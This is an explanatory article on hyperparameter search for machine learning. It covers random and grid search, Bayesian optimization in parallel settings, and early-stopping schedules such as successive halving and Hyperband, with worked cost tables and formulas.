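# Parallel hyperparameter search, early stopping and what small training runs predict

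## Hyperparameter search and what parallel runs can save

Hyperparameter search means finding good settings for training a machine learning model. These settings, called hyperparameters, control things like the model's size and how fast it changes during training. Engineers usually train the model many times with different values and keep the best result. A single run can take anywhere from minutes to months, so they spread the runs over many machines, stop the weak ones early, and often try settings on short runs or small models first.

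Most of the research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them. In each training step, the network processes some examples, a formula called the loss measures how wrong its answers are, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The program repeats this step thousands or millions of times. One pass through all the training examples is called an epoch.

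The program needs some settings from outside before it can start. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Training is slow if the rate is too low, and the weights overshoot good values and may never settle if it is too high. The batch size is the number of examples the network processes before each change to the weights. A larger batch gives a steadier estimate of which way to move them but uses more data per step. Width, the number of units in each layer, largely determines the number of weights, and so how much the network can learn and how much computation each step takes.

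A low loss on the training examples does not prove that a model is good, because a network with enough weights can memorise them. Engineers therefore keep some examples, the validation set, out of training and compare models by their loss on those examples, the validation loss. Hyperparameters need to be chosen by validation loss too. For example, many models have a setting that penalises large weights to discourage memorising. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, that choosing the strength of this penalty by training loss would always select the smallest value available, whatever the data. After a long search, even the winner's validation loss is slightly too optimistic, because part of its lead is luck. A fair final figure needs a third set of examples that played no part in the search.

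### Why the values have to come from trials

The problem is easy to write down. Let λ stand for a full set of hyperparameter values, D for the training set, V for the validation set and A for the training procedure. Training produces the model A(D, λ), and the search looks for the λ that minimises

f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V),

where M is the validation loss or some other measure of error. The trouble is the A in the middle. To learn the value of f at one point, someone has to carry out an entire training run.

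Nobody has a formula for f that could replace the runs, and f is hard to search without one. According to Franceschi and colleagues, it can have several low points, wide flat stretches and sudden jumps. Some hyperparameters are whole numbers or choices from a list, so there is no slope to follow. Some exist only when others take certain values. For example, a network has a fourth-layer width only if it has at least four layers. The measurements are also noisy, because training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs with identical settings end with slightly different losses.

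The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each added hyperparameter. *What Is Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives typical ranges for a simple network: a learning rate of 0.000001 to 0.1, a batch size of 8 to 256, and 32 to 1,024 units per layer. Ten values of each make 1,000 combinations. Training a standard image-recognition network on a small collection of pictures takes more than two hours on one modest rented machine, so 1,000 such runs in a row would take at least 83 days.

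Values that worked before are of limited help because the best settings change with the network and the data. Developers of large language models have tried to predict these changes with formulas, but fitting the formulas takes many training runs. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports training 120 language models from scratch with different learning rates and batch sizes to find the best pairs. Formulas from different teams also do not agree very well. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a recent language model, compares its developers' formula with another developer's at the same batch size and for the same type of training algorithm. The first gave a learning rate of 0.00051, and the second gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a difference in how the two teams lower the rate during training. The fit also depended strongly on which text the developers used to measure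 the loss. Still, a team that borrowed the published formula could have started well away from the value fitted to its own trials.

Good settings can matter as much as a better design. In a 2015 experiment described in a survey by Franceschi and colleagues, Yogatama and colleagues tuned logistic regression, a very simple text classifier, to judge whether product reviews were positive or negative. It reached 91.56 percent accuracy, while two state-of-the-art neural networks of the time reached 91.58 and 92.22 percent. In another case from the survey, automatic tuning of the Go program AlphaGo raised its win rate against an untuned copy from 50 to 66.5 percent.

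Most of the computing budget at the AI companies for which figures exist now goes to work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing in 2024. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The remainder includes spending on generating artificial training data and on models that were never released, so it gives only an upper limit on the cost of hyperparameter search.

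### Two ways to spend less

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameter values. A trial is a full or partial training run of one configuration. A worker is a machine or group of chips that runs one trial at a time. The resource is what the search allocates among trials, such as training steps, epochs or examples, and R is the maximum amount that any one configuration may receive.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) divides the methods for saving effort into configuration selection and configuration evaluation. Configuration selection means choosing better configurations to try, by using the results of finished trials to find regions that look promising and drawing the next configurations from them. Much of this work is model-guided search, which fits a statistical model to the finished trials and uses it to choose new ones. If it works, the search needs fewer trials.

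Configuration evaluation reduces training by not giving every configuration the full resource R, though it may still draw configurations purely at random. A 64-epoch run produces a usable model after every epoch without extra training, so the search can check the validation loss early, drop the configurations that are doing badly and give the remaining resource to the others. This can also drop a configuration that starts slowly but would have ended with the lowest loss.

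Nothing prevents a method from doing both, and several do. But selection and evaluation behave very differently once there are many workers.

### One hundred configurations, one day each

Suppose a team wants to try 100 configurations, all listed in advance, and each takes exactly one day to train on one worker. Wall-clock time is the time from start to finish. Machine time is the total time the workers spend training, measured here in worker-days. The speed-up is the wall-clock time on one worker divided by the wall-clock time on many, and parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of workers.

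| Workers | Machine time | Wall-clock time | Idle workers | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 worker-days | 100 days | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 100 worker-days | 10 days | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 worker-days | 1 day | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 worker-days | 1 day | 900 | 100 | 10% |

With up to 100 workers, the team gets its answer sooner for the same machine time. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern for random search, where no trial depends on any other, so running K trials at a time reaches a given result K times faster. Adding more than 100 workers doesn't shorten the search further, because no trial can finish in less than a day. If the team rents 1,000 workers for that day, it pays for 1,000 worker-days and uses 100.

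The table slightly overstates the benefit of parallel work, because its numbers divide evenly. The search takes two days with either 50 or 60 workers, but 20 of the 60 are idle on the second day. Real trials also differ in length, for example because wide networks take longer to train than narrow ones. Suppose that ten of the 100 configurations take two days instead of one, and that the team runs its trials on ten workers in rounds of ten. If each round happens to contain one of these longer trials, every round lasts two days and the search takes 20 days, with nine workers idle half the time. If each worker instead starts the next configuration as soon as it is free, the same 110 worker-days of training fit into 11 or 12 days.

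That remedy works only because the team listed its configurations in advance. Suppose a model-guided search can find an equally good configuration in 20 trials, but chooses each one only after seeing the result of the one before. It needs 20 worker-days of machine time, a fifth of what the full list needs, but it takes 20 days of wall-clock time whether the team has one worker or 1,000. The full list takes 20 days with five workers, ten days with ten, and one day with 100. The difference comes from serial depth, the length of the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before. The full list has a serial depth of 1, and the model-guided search has a depth of 20. A search that proposes ten configurations at a time has a shorter chain, but it has to choose each one without knowing the results of the other nine.

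Early stopping saves machine time with much less waiting. The team could train all 100 configurations for a tenth of a day, then train only the best ten to the end. The short runs take 10 worker-days and finishing the best ten takes 9, for a total of 19 worker-days instead of 100. The search takes 19 days on one worker and 1.9 days on ten workers, compared with ten days for the full list on ten workers. On 100 workers it still takes one day, but 90 of them are free for other work after the first tenth of a day. With the original 100 worker-days, the team could instead try more than 500 configurations. Early stopping can't shorten the search to less than one day, because the best configurations still have to train in full.

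In *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) aimed to find a good configuration within a small multiple of time(R), the time needed to train a single model with the full resource. They wanted to achieve this even in large searches that have to cover far more configurations than there are workers.

So far each trial has stayed on one worker. A team with 1,000 workers and 100 configurations can also split the workers into groups of ten, with each group training one configuration. If the training divided perfectly, all 100 trials would finish in 2.4 hours, and the machine time would still be 100 worker-days. In practice the gain per chip falls as more chips share a run, so the trials would take longer than 2.4 hours and use more machine time.

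Spreading one trial over many chips shortens the wait for a single result, while running many trials at once produces more results per day. With ten workers and perfect division of the work, 100 trials take ten days whether they run ten at a time for a day each or one at a time for 2.4 hours each. Running them one at a time lets each new choice draw on all the earlier results, which model-guided search needs, but it loses more time to the overhead of splitting a trial across workers.

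A search that trains its winning configuration to the end takes at least as long as one full run on a given type of worker, and adding more workers of the same type does not reduce this minimum time. One question is how close a method can get to the minimum when configurations far outnumber workers, trials differ in length and some choices have to wait for earlier results. Another is whether shorter runs or smaller models can replace the full run, and so reduce the minimum, without ranking the wrong configuration first.

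## Choosing settings at random or from earlier results

Grid search and random search both fix the whole list of configurations before any training starts, so every trial can run at the same time. In grid search, the engineer picks a few values for each hyperparameter and trains every combination of them. In random search, the engineer picks a range for each hyperparameter, and a program draws each configuration independently from those ranges. A grid wastes most of its trials when only some of the hyperparameters matter, even though it looks more thorough.

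### Nine trials and one setting that matters

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) shows why grid search wastes trials, using an example with nine trials and two hyperparameters, only one of which has much effect. Suppose the learning rate matters and the penalty on large weights hardly does. A grid of three learning rates and three penalties tests each learning rate three times, with nearly the same loss each time. Nine random draws test nine different learning rates. If the good values lie in a narrow band between two of the grid's learning rates, the grid misses them, but one of the random draws may well land there.

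The waste in grid search grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Trying three values for each of five hyperparameters takes 243 trials but tests only three learning rates. If only the learning rate matters, 240 of those trials are repeats. Random search avoids this waste and covers the hyperparameters that matter as well as if it had searched only those.

Bergstra and Bengio found in their own trials that only a few hyperparameters mattered for most data sets, and that these differed from one data set to another. An engineer who knew in advance which ones mattered for a data set could build a better grid by giving them more values, but a single grid fine enough for all the data sets would waste trials on each one. With only one or two hyperparameters, a grid works well and random search is slightly less efficient.

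To test the argument, they repeated tuning experiments that Larochelle and colleagues published in 2007, replacing the original method with random search. The networks had to classify small images. Several of the data sets contained handwritten digits, made harder to read by rotation or by a background of random noise or photographs. Each digit set had 10,000 training images, 2,000 validation images and 50,000 test images. For ordinary neural networks, random search over the same ranges found models at least as good as the grid's in a small fraction of the computing time. With the same computing time and wider ranges, it found better models.

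Deep belief networks, an older design that learns one layer at a time, were a harder test for random search. They had 32 hyperparameters, which the earlier team had tuned by combining grids with manual adjustment. Random search did equally well on four of the seven data sets, better on one and worse on two. People who study earlier results before choosing the next trial can evidently still beat random search on some problems.

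Independent trials are also convenient on a large cluster. If a machine fails during a random search, the remaining trials are still a fair sample, whereas a grid would be missing a point. The team can add 20 more random trials at any time, which would not fit naturally into a grid. Independence also lets researchers estimate how much the results of small searches vary. Bergstra and Bengio trained 256 random configurations on one task and treated them as 32 separate searches of eight trials each. Based on the spread of results, they advised anyone repeating the experiment to look for a problem other than the hyperparameters if none of the first four trials exceeded 70 percent accuracy.

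### How many random trials are enough

Call a configuration good if it belongs to the best fraction q of all the configurations in the search ranges. One random draw misses the good ones with probability 1 − q. The draws are independent, so n of them all miss with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of the n trials is good is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

For the best 5 percent, q is 0.05. The chance that none of 59 trials lands in that group is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, so the chance of finding at least one good configuration is just over 95 percent. With 58 trials, it is just under 95 percent. Reaching the same confidence for the best 1 percent takes 299 trials. The formula does not include the number of hyperparameters, so the required number of trials is the same for two hyperparameters as for 32.

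All 59 trials can run at once because the search has a serial depth of 1. A team with 59 workers gets its answer when the slowest run ends.

Which settings count as the best 5 percent depends on the ranges the engineer chose and how the program draws from them. For example, if the program draws learning rates evenly between 0.000001 and 0.1, about 90 percent of the draws are above 0.01, and very small rates hardly ever come up. Engineers therefore usually draw learning rates on a logarithmic scale, which gives each factor of ten an equal share of the trials. If the ranges leave out the good values, even the best 5 percent of settings will perform poorly.

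### What extra trials gain

The formula gives the chance of hitting the best 5 percent of configurations, but not how much worse those are than the very best. That depends on how quickly the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) found that a model they call the noisy quadratic fits well near the best configuration. In this model, the average loss rises with the square of the distance from the best configuration, and random differences between training runs add noise that follows a bell curve of constant width.

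The bowl can be steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of independent directions in which changing the settings matters near the best configuration. For instance, if only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, the two would count as one hyperparameter.

Let α be the lowest average loss that any configuration can reach, and β the highest loss in the region where the bowl shape holds. To stay within a small amount e of α, a configuration has to lie within a distance proportional to √e of the best one in every direction that matters. With γ such directions, the share of configurations that qualify is proportional to (√e)^γ. Without noise, the share of configurations in the region with a loss of y or less is

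F(y) = ((y − α) / (β − α))^(γ/2).

With γ = 1, the configurations in the best 5 percent of the region all lie within 0.25 percent of the way from α to β. With γ = 2 they lie within 5 percent, and with γ = 4 within about 22 percent.

To check the model, Lourie, He and Cho trained 1,024 random configurations each of a language model with 33 million weights, a text classifier and an image-recognition network. The formula that includes noise closely matched the results for the best 44 percent of configurations of the language model, 57 percent of the text classifier and 34 percent of the image network. They also took eight configurations of the image network, ranging from bad to good, and trained each one 128 times. In all but the two worst, the error rate varied by about the same amount between identical runs, with a standard deviation of around 0.12 percentage points.

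The estimated effective number of hyperparameters, γ, was small. It was 2 for each of three image networks of different ages, tuned over the same seven hyperparameters, and 1 for each of two text classifiers, tuned over five.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used the model to work out how fast random search approaches the best possible loss. If M is now the number of random trials, the best of them typically ranks in about the top 1/M of configurations. Setting F(y) equal to 1/M gives

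y − α = (β − α) M^(−2/γ).

The expected excess loss, meaning the gap between the best trial and α, shrinks at this same rate, up to a constant. Quadrupling the number of trials therefore divides the excess loss by 16 when γ is 1, but only by 2 when γ is 4. Their exact formula for the case without noise gives these values:

| Effective number of hyperparameters (γ) | Expected excess loss after 100 trials, as a share of β − α | After 400 trials |
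|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019% | 0.0012% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 4.4% |

The rule can also give the number of trials needed to reach a fixed quality. In an example from Lourie, Cho and colleagues, a search that needs 100 trials when γ is 2 needs about 14 when γ is 1 and 858 when it is 3, if α and β stay the same. With enough workers, the extra trials use more machine time but don't make the search take longer, because they all run at the same time. The value of γ can change with model size, which matters for tests on small models.

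The derivation ignores random variation between runs, so the rule becomes less reliable once the excess loss is smaller than that variation. Luck then increasingly determines which trial has the lowest measured loss. More trials keep lowering the best measured loss, eventually below α, without finding a configuration that is better on average. At that point, retraining the few leading configurations with new random seeds makes more sense than drawing new configurations.

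A team can use the model to judge whether its own search is worth continuing. Lourie, He and Cho used 48 trials from each of their three large searches to forecast the results of a longer search. Forecasts made with the model extended past all 48 trials, whereas without it the margins of error became too wide to be useful after eight.

### Using finished trials to choose the next one

Random search doesn't use the results of earlier trials. Even if the first 20 trials show that high learning rates fail, the 21st is as likely to have a high learning rate as the first was. Model-guided search is meant to use earlier results to avoid settings that are likely to fail, and its best-known form is Bayesian optimization.

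*Optimizing Hyperparameters with Conformal Quantile Regression* (Salinas, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for choosing settings from earlier results. The search starts by training a few random configurations. It fits a statistical model to their losses, uses the model to score many untried configurations, and trains the one with the highest score. It then adds the new result to its data and repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

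The usual choice of model is a Gaussian process. For any untried configuration λ it gives a predicted loss, μ(λ), and an uncertainty, σ(λ). It relies on a formula called a kernel, written κ, which measures how similar two configurations are, and it assumes that similar configurations have similar losses:

μ(λ) = k(λ)ᵀ (K + ζI)⁻¹ y

σ²(λ) = κ(λ, λ) − k(λ)ᵀ (K + ζI)⁻¹ k(λ)

Here y is the list of losses from finished trials, measured relative to a typical value. K is the table of similarities between those trials, k(λ) lists the similarity of λ to each of them, ζ allows for noise, and I is the identity matrix. The first line is a weighted sum of the earlier losses. The second line starts with the uncertainty about the loss at λ before any trials and subtracts the amount that the finished trials remove, so σ is small close to earlier trials and large far from them.

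The score has to reward both a low predicted loss and high uncertainty. A common choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which a configuration would beat the best loss so far, counting zero whenever it would not. Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00, configuration A has a predicted loss of 2.98 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and configuration B has a predicted loss of 3.02 with an uncertainty of 0.10. A is almost certain to beat 3.00 slightly, and its expected improvement is about 0.020. B will probably be worse than 3.00 but could be much better, and its expected improvement is about 0.031, so the program trains B.

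*Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and colleagues, 2011) introduced the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which reaches a similar decision without predicting losses. It divides the finished trials into a good group and the rest, then estimates each group's density across the search space by placing a small bump at each trial and adding the bumps up. This is called a Parzen or kernel density estimator. The program draws candidates from the good group's density and trains the one with the highest ratio of good-group density to the other group's density. Suppose six of the ten best trials used a learning rate near 0.001, but only three of the other 30 did. That region holds 60 percent of the good trials and 10 percent of the rest, a ratio of six, so the search favours it. The tree structure handles hyperparameters that exist only when others take certain values, such as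 the width of a fourth layer.

### Proposals for many workers at once

Each of these methods gets its advantage from the results of earlier trials, but when trials run in parallel, fewer results are available for each choice. Suppose ten workers become free at the same time. The program fits its model and assigns the first worker configuration B, which has the highest score. It has no new results when it chooses for the other workers, so it picks B each time, and all ten train the same configuration.

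The "constant liar" method prevents this by making up results for unfinished trials. After proposing B, the program records a false loss for it, such as the best loss so far, and refits the model. The uncertainty around B falls sharply, B's expected improvement drops to almost nothing, and the next proposal goes to A or somewhere else. The program repeats this for each free worker, using the same false loss for every unfinished trial, and replaces the false losses with real ones as trials finish. A high false loss drives other proposals away from the unfinished trials, while a low one lets them gather nearby.

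The formula for σ contains the positions of the trials but not their losses, so as long as the kernel stays the same, the program can correctly calculate how much each unfinished trial will reduce the uncertainty. The false value affects only the predicted losses. But the program still has to choose the tenth trial without the results of the first nine, however well it spreads them out.

Adding randomness to the choice is another way to avoid duplicates. Salinas and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which the program draws a plausible loss for each candidate from the model's predictions and trains the candidate with the lowest draw. Two workers that request a configuration at the same moment will usually get different ones.

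With ten workers, a synchronous search proposes ten configurations at a time and waits for all of them to finish before proposing more. An asynchronous search proposes a new one whenever a worker is free, using the results available so far. This keeps the workers busy, but every proposal after the first ten is still made without the results of the nine trials still running. Early results also come disproportionately from configurations that train quickly, such as narrow networks, so the model guiding the search is initially fitted mostly to those.

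The loss of information depends on the ratio of workers to trials. If 100 trials of equal length run on four workers, the last proposals can draw on about 96 results. On 50 workers, half the trials have to start before any result exists. On 100 workers, all of them do, so the model has no results to use in choosing settings.

### Joining the model to early stopping

A method that stops weak runs early can also use a model of earlier results to choose its configurations. In 2018 Falkner, Klein and Hutter published BOHB, short for Bayesian optimization and Hyperband. Hyperband is a schedule for how many configurations to start, how long to train them before comparing them, and which to continue. The original version draws configurations at random. BOHB keeps the schedule but, as Salinas and colleagues explain, replaces the random draws with proposals from kernel density estimators like those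 of the tree-structured Parzen estimator.

Early stopping makes the model harder to fit, because most configurations never reach the full resource R. A configuration's loss after two epochs isn't comparable with another's after 64. BOHB fits a separate model at each resource level and uses the one for the highest level that has enough results, so its proposals are based on short runs at first and on longer ones later. It also draws a fixed share of its configurations at random, in case the short runs point to the wrong region.

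Separate models ignore the connection between a configuration's early and late losses. A joint model can include it, but only with strong assumptions about how losses fall during training. Salinas and colleagues used a simpler method, giving the model only the last loss recorded for each configuration, however long it had trained. Early stopping leaves weak configurations with the high losses of short runs, while strong ones train longer and reach lower losses, which widens the gap between them. The ranking is still correct if the weaker runs would not have overtaken the stronger ones with more training.

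### When a model beats random draws

Bergstra and colleagues provided early evidence for model-guided search. They found random search good enough for ordinary neural networks on several data sets but unreliable for deep belief networks. On the hardest deep belief network problems, their model-guided methods found significantly better results than any published before.

Early stopping makes random search much stronger, and using a model to choose configurations improves on it less consistently. Salinas and colleagues compared methods on 13 simulated tuning tasks, with four asynchronous workers and 30 repetitions of each search. Their random baseline was asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA, which draws configurations at random and stops the weak ones early. Most of the established methods that combined a model with early stopping, a group that included BOHB, were not statistically distinguishable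 from ASHA. Their own method was significantly better than ASHA throughout the search.

The difference came largely from how accurately the model estimated the uncertainty in its predictions. A standard Gaussian process assumes that noise is the same for all settings, but training runs with a very high learning rate can vary far more than others. Lourie, He and Cho saw a similar pattern in repeated image runs, where the noise was constant among good configurations and larger among the worst. Salinas and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with decision trees that predict a range of losses, and corrected the width of that range using trials left out of the fit. Without the correction, their method did much worse. The Gaussian process was better calibrated with only 16 finished trials, but with 1,024 its predictions were less accurate and took about nine times as long to compute.

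In *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) used model-guided search to tune the further training of a large language model with 8 billion weights. They searched over the mix of nine data sources and several training settings at once. The search was limited to 50,000 training steps, enough for 50 full runs of 1,000 steps. Their method, JoBS, uses 30 full runs to train a small neural network to predict a final score from the first 100 steps. The remaining 20,000 steps go to 200 runs of 100 steps, and Bayesian optimization uses the predicted scores to choose the data mix and settings for each.

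JoBS reached 86.0 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the best combination of separate methods for choosing data and settings reached 75.2 percent. JoBS had an advantage in this comparison because the other methods did not use the test scores to guide their choices. JoBS also beat ordinary Bayesian optimization on all six language tasks. But the main experiments do not include a random search with the same predictor. Much of the gain could come from replacing full runs with short ones, and 200 random short runs might have produced part of it. The results therefore support JoBS as a whole, but don't measure how much better guided choices are than random ones.

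The M^(−2/γ) rule gives a rough estimate of how many more random trials would match such an advantage. If a model halves the excess loss for a given number of trials, random search needs 2^(γ/2) times as many trials to match it, which is about 1.4 times as many when γ is 1, twice as many when it is 2 and four times as many when it is 4. At the values of 1 and 2 that Lourie, He and Cho estimated, a team with idle workers can run the extra random trials in parallel without waiting longer.

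Choosing settings from earlier results is more useful with few workers. A team that runs 59 trials on 59 workers has to choose every configuration before the first result arrives, so it has no results to fit a model to. On four workers, the same trials take about 15 times as long as one run, and the team has dozens of results to learn from before it starts the last trial.

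## Stopping weak runs early with successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving trains every configuration briefly, keeps the best fraction, trains those for longer, and repeats until the remaining configurations have received the full resource R. Clearly bad configurations therefore receive very little training, and the method chooses between good ones later, when their losses are closer to the final values.

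Franceschi and colleagues trace the idea of stopping weak candidates early to racing, a 1994 method that runs candidates side by side and replaces one as soon as there is enough statistical evidence against it. Successive halving instead drops a fixed fraction of candidates at fixed points, without a statistical test.

### Nine configurations on three rungs

The method needs four numbers: how many configurations to start (n), the least training that any of them receives (r), the most that any of them may receive (R), and the reduction factor (η). It then works as follows:

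1. Draw n configurations at random.
2. Train each one for r units of the resource and measure its validation loss.
3. Keep the best 1/η of the configurations and drop the rest.
4. Train the survivors until each has received η times as much as before, and measure their losses again. Return to step 3, or stop if they have reached R.

A rung is a resource level at which the method compares configurations, and a promotion moves a configuration to the next rung. The original version used η = 2, which gave successive halving its name.

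In their paper on ASHA, the asynchronous version of this method, Li and colleagues trace an example with n = 9, r = 1, R = 9 and η = 3. If the resource is epochs, the costs are:

| Rung | Configurations | Epochs each has received | Cost if runs restart at each rung | Cost if runs resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | | | 27 | 21 |

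Training all nine configurations in full would take 81 epochs. Successive halving takes a third of that, or about a quarter if the program saves each model and resumes training the ones it promotes.

Without resuming, every rung costs the same, because the number of configurations falls by the same factor as the training per configuration rises. Rung i holds n/η^i configurations with rη^i units each, which multiplies out to nr. There are log_η(R/r) + 1 rungs, so the whole search costs

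nr (log_η(R/r) + 1),

compared with nR for training everything in full. The saving grows quickly with longer training. With 81 configurations, R = 81 and the same r and η, successive halving costs 405 epochs and full training costs 6,561.

Successive halving drops six of the nine configurations after one epoch. If the configuration that would have finished best ranks fourth by then, it is dropped too.

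### When the best configuration is sure to survive

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, worked out how much training rules out this mistake. They treated the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines. Each configuration is an arm, and pulling it means training that configuration for a fixed number of further steps, which gives a new validation loss. The aim is to find the arm with the lowest final loss in as few pulls as possible.

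In the standard version of the problem, every pull gives an independent random payout, so it is possible to predict statistically how quickly an arm's average approaches its true value. A training loss, by contrast, depends on all the training before it, its curve can rise as well as fall, and nobody knows in advance how soon it will level off. Jamieson and Talwalkar assumed only that each configuration's loss approaches a limit and that the order in which the search trains configurations doesn't affect their curves. They called this version non-stochastic best-arm identification.

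With assumptions this weak, no amount of training can prove that a configuration is the best, or even close to it, because a loss that has been flat for 1,000 steps could still fall later. The guarantee holds if the budget is large enough, but an engineer can't check that during a search.

Let L₁ to Lₙ be the limits of the configurations' losses, ordered from best to worst. Let g(t) be the furthest any configuration's loss can still be from its limit after t units of training, and let T(x) be the training needed to bring g down to x. Two losses must be in the right order once each is closer to its limit than half the gap between the limits. For example, if two configurations will end at 3.00 and 3.10, both losses have to be within 0.05 of their limits. If g(t) is 1/t, that takes 20 units of training. If the limits are 3.00 and 3.40, it takes five.

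For η = 2, Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving returns the best of the n configurations if its total budget is greater than

2 ⌈log₂ n⌉ × max over i ≥ 2 of i (1 + T((Lᵢ − L₁)/2)),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The factor i is what makes this cheaper than equal training. The best configuration drops out only if at least half of the configurations on its rung have lower losses. With 64 left, the runs only need to be long enough to separate the best from the 33rd and those below it, and these gaps are usually large. The small gap to the second-best matters only near the end, when few configurations remain and each can have much more training.

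If all n configurations receive equal training, each needs enough to separate the best from the second-best. That takes a total budget of n × T((L₂ − L₁)/2), and Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that for some loss curves any smaller budget fails. In their example, the limits are evenly spaced and g falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. Successive halving then needs a budget proportional to 4n log₂ n, while equal training needs n². The two budgets are equal at 16 configurations. At 256, successive halving needs an eighth of the equal-training budget, and at 1,024 it needs about a twenty-sixth.

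The required budget rises if losses settle slowly or if the best configurations' limiting losses are close together, since both make T larger. It also depends on the slowest configuration, because g covers the worst case among all of them. The guarantee applies only to the configurations in the search, so if all n random draws are poor, the one that successive halving selects will be poor too.

A second result applies when the budget B is too small. The chosen configuration's limit then exceeds the best one by at most 2⌈log₂ n⌉ × g(B/(n⌈log₂ n⌉)), compared with 2g(B/n) for equal training. Jamieson and Talwalkar concluded that successive halving can't do much worse than equal training, but its bound can be much higher. With 256 configurations and g proportional to 1/t, the bound for successive halving is 64 times the bound for equal training.

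In experiments, successive halving was much faster than training every configuration equally. When Jamieson and Talwalkar tried 100 configurations of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, successive halving reached the same low error in less than a tenth of the time. On a film-rating prediction task with 64 configurations, equal training took two to eight times as long as successive halving to reach a given error.

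They also compared successive halving with other bandit methods on a simple regression task. Some of these needed fewer training steps but took longer overall, because they measured the validation loss after every step. Successive halving measures it only about 2n times, however long the runs are.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

Successive halving requires the user to choose n, the number of configurations to start with. With a budget B of 405 epochs, a team could start 81 configurations and give them an average of five epochs each, or train five configurations for 81 epochs each. In the Hyperband paper, Li and colleagues call this tradeoff the "n versus B/n" problem.

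A few long runs are better when losses settle slowly or most configurations end up about equally good, because the differences are hard to see in short runs. Many short runs are better when bad configurations can be identified quickly or good ones are rare. An engineer tuning a new model usually doesn't know which case applies.

Successive halving can find a good configuration with a much smaller budget than training every configuration equally. Suppose that g(t) falls in proportion to t^(−1/a), so that a larger a means slower settling, and that the share of configurations within a small distance Δ of the best possible loss is proportional to Δ^b. Finding one of these takes a number of draws proportional to Δ^(−b), and recognising it takes training proportional to Δ^(−a). Equal training gives every draw that much training, so its budget grows as the product, Δ^(−(a+b)). Successive halving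 gives long training to only a few configurations, so with the right n its budget grows only as Δ^(−max(a,b)), apart from logarithmic factors.

In the quadratic model of Lourie, He and Cho, b is half the effective number of hyperparameters, so b is 1 when there are two. If a is also 1, halving Δ takes four times the budget with equal training, but only about twice the budget with successive halving.

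### Hyperband's five brackets

Hyperband deals with the uncertainty about n by trying several values. It runs successive halving repeatedly, each time with fewer configurations and a later first cut. Each of these runs is a bracket. The schedule from Li and colleagues for R = 81 and η = 3 has five:

| Bracket (s) | Configurations × units each, rung by rung | Total cost | Configurations trained in full |
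|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 × 1, 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 405 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 × 3, 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 324 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 × 9, 3 × 27, 1 × 81 | 243 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 × 27, 2 × 81 | 324 | 2 |
| 0 | 5 × 81 | 405 | 5 |

Bracket 4 is the most aggressive, meaning it makes its first cut earliest. Bracket 0 makes no early cuts, so it is a random search with five full runs. The whole schedule tries 128 configurations, trains ten of them in full and uses 1,701 units, compared with 10,368 for training all 128 in full.

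Under the general formula in the same paper, bracket s starts with ⌈(s_max + 1)η^s/(s + 1)⌉ configurations, where s_max is the highest bracket number. This gives the three middle brackets 34, 15 and 8 configurations instead of 27, 9 and 6, which brings each bracket's total resource use closer to 405.

Hyperband uses some of its compute on brackets that turn out to be unsuitable. If the most aggressive bracket is the right one for a task, the full schedule uses 4.2 times as much compute as that bracket alone. Li and colleagues proved that, in general, Hyperband needs a budget only logarithmic factors larger than successive halving does with the best n. They recommend an η of 3 or 4 and found that the results depend little on the exact value.

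The Hyperband and ASHA papers number their brackets in opposite directions. In the Hyperband paper, s is the number of early cuts, so the bracket with the highest number is the most aggressive. In the ASHA paper, s is the number of low rungs a bracket skips, so bracket 0 is the most aggressive. The ASHA paper's example also starts every bracket with the same number of configurations, whereas Hyperband keeps the brackets' total budgets roughly equal. In that example, nine configurations use 27 units of budget in bracket 0, 54 in bracket 1 and 81 in bracket 2.

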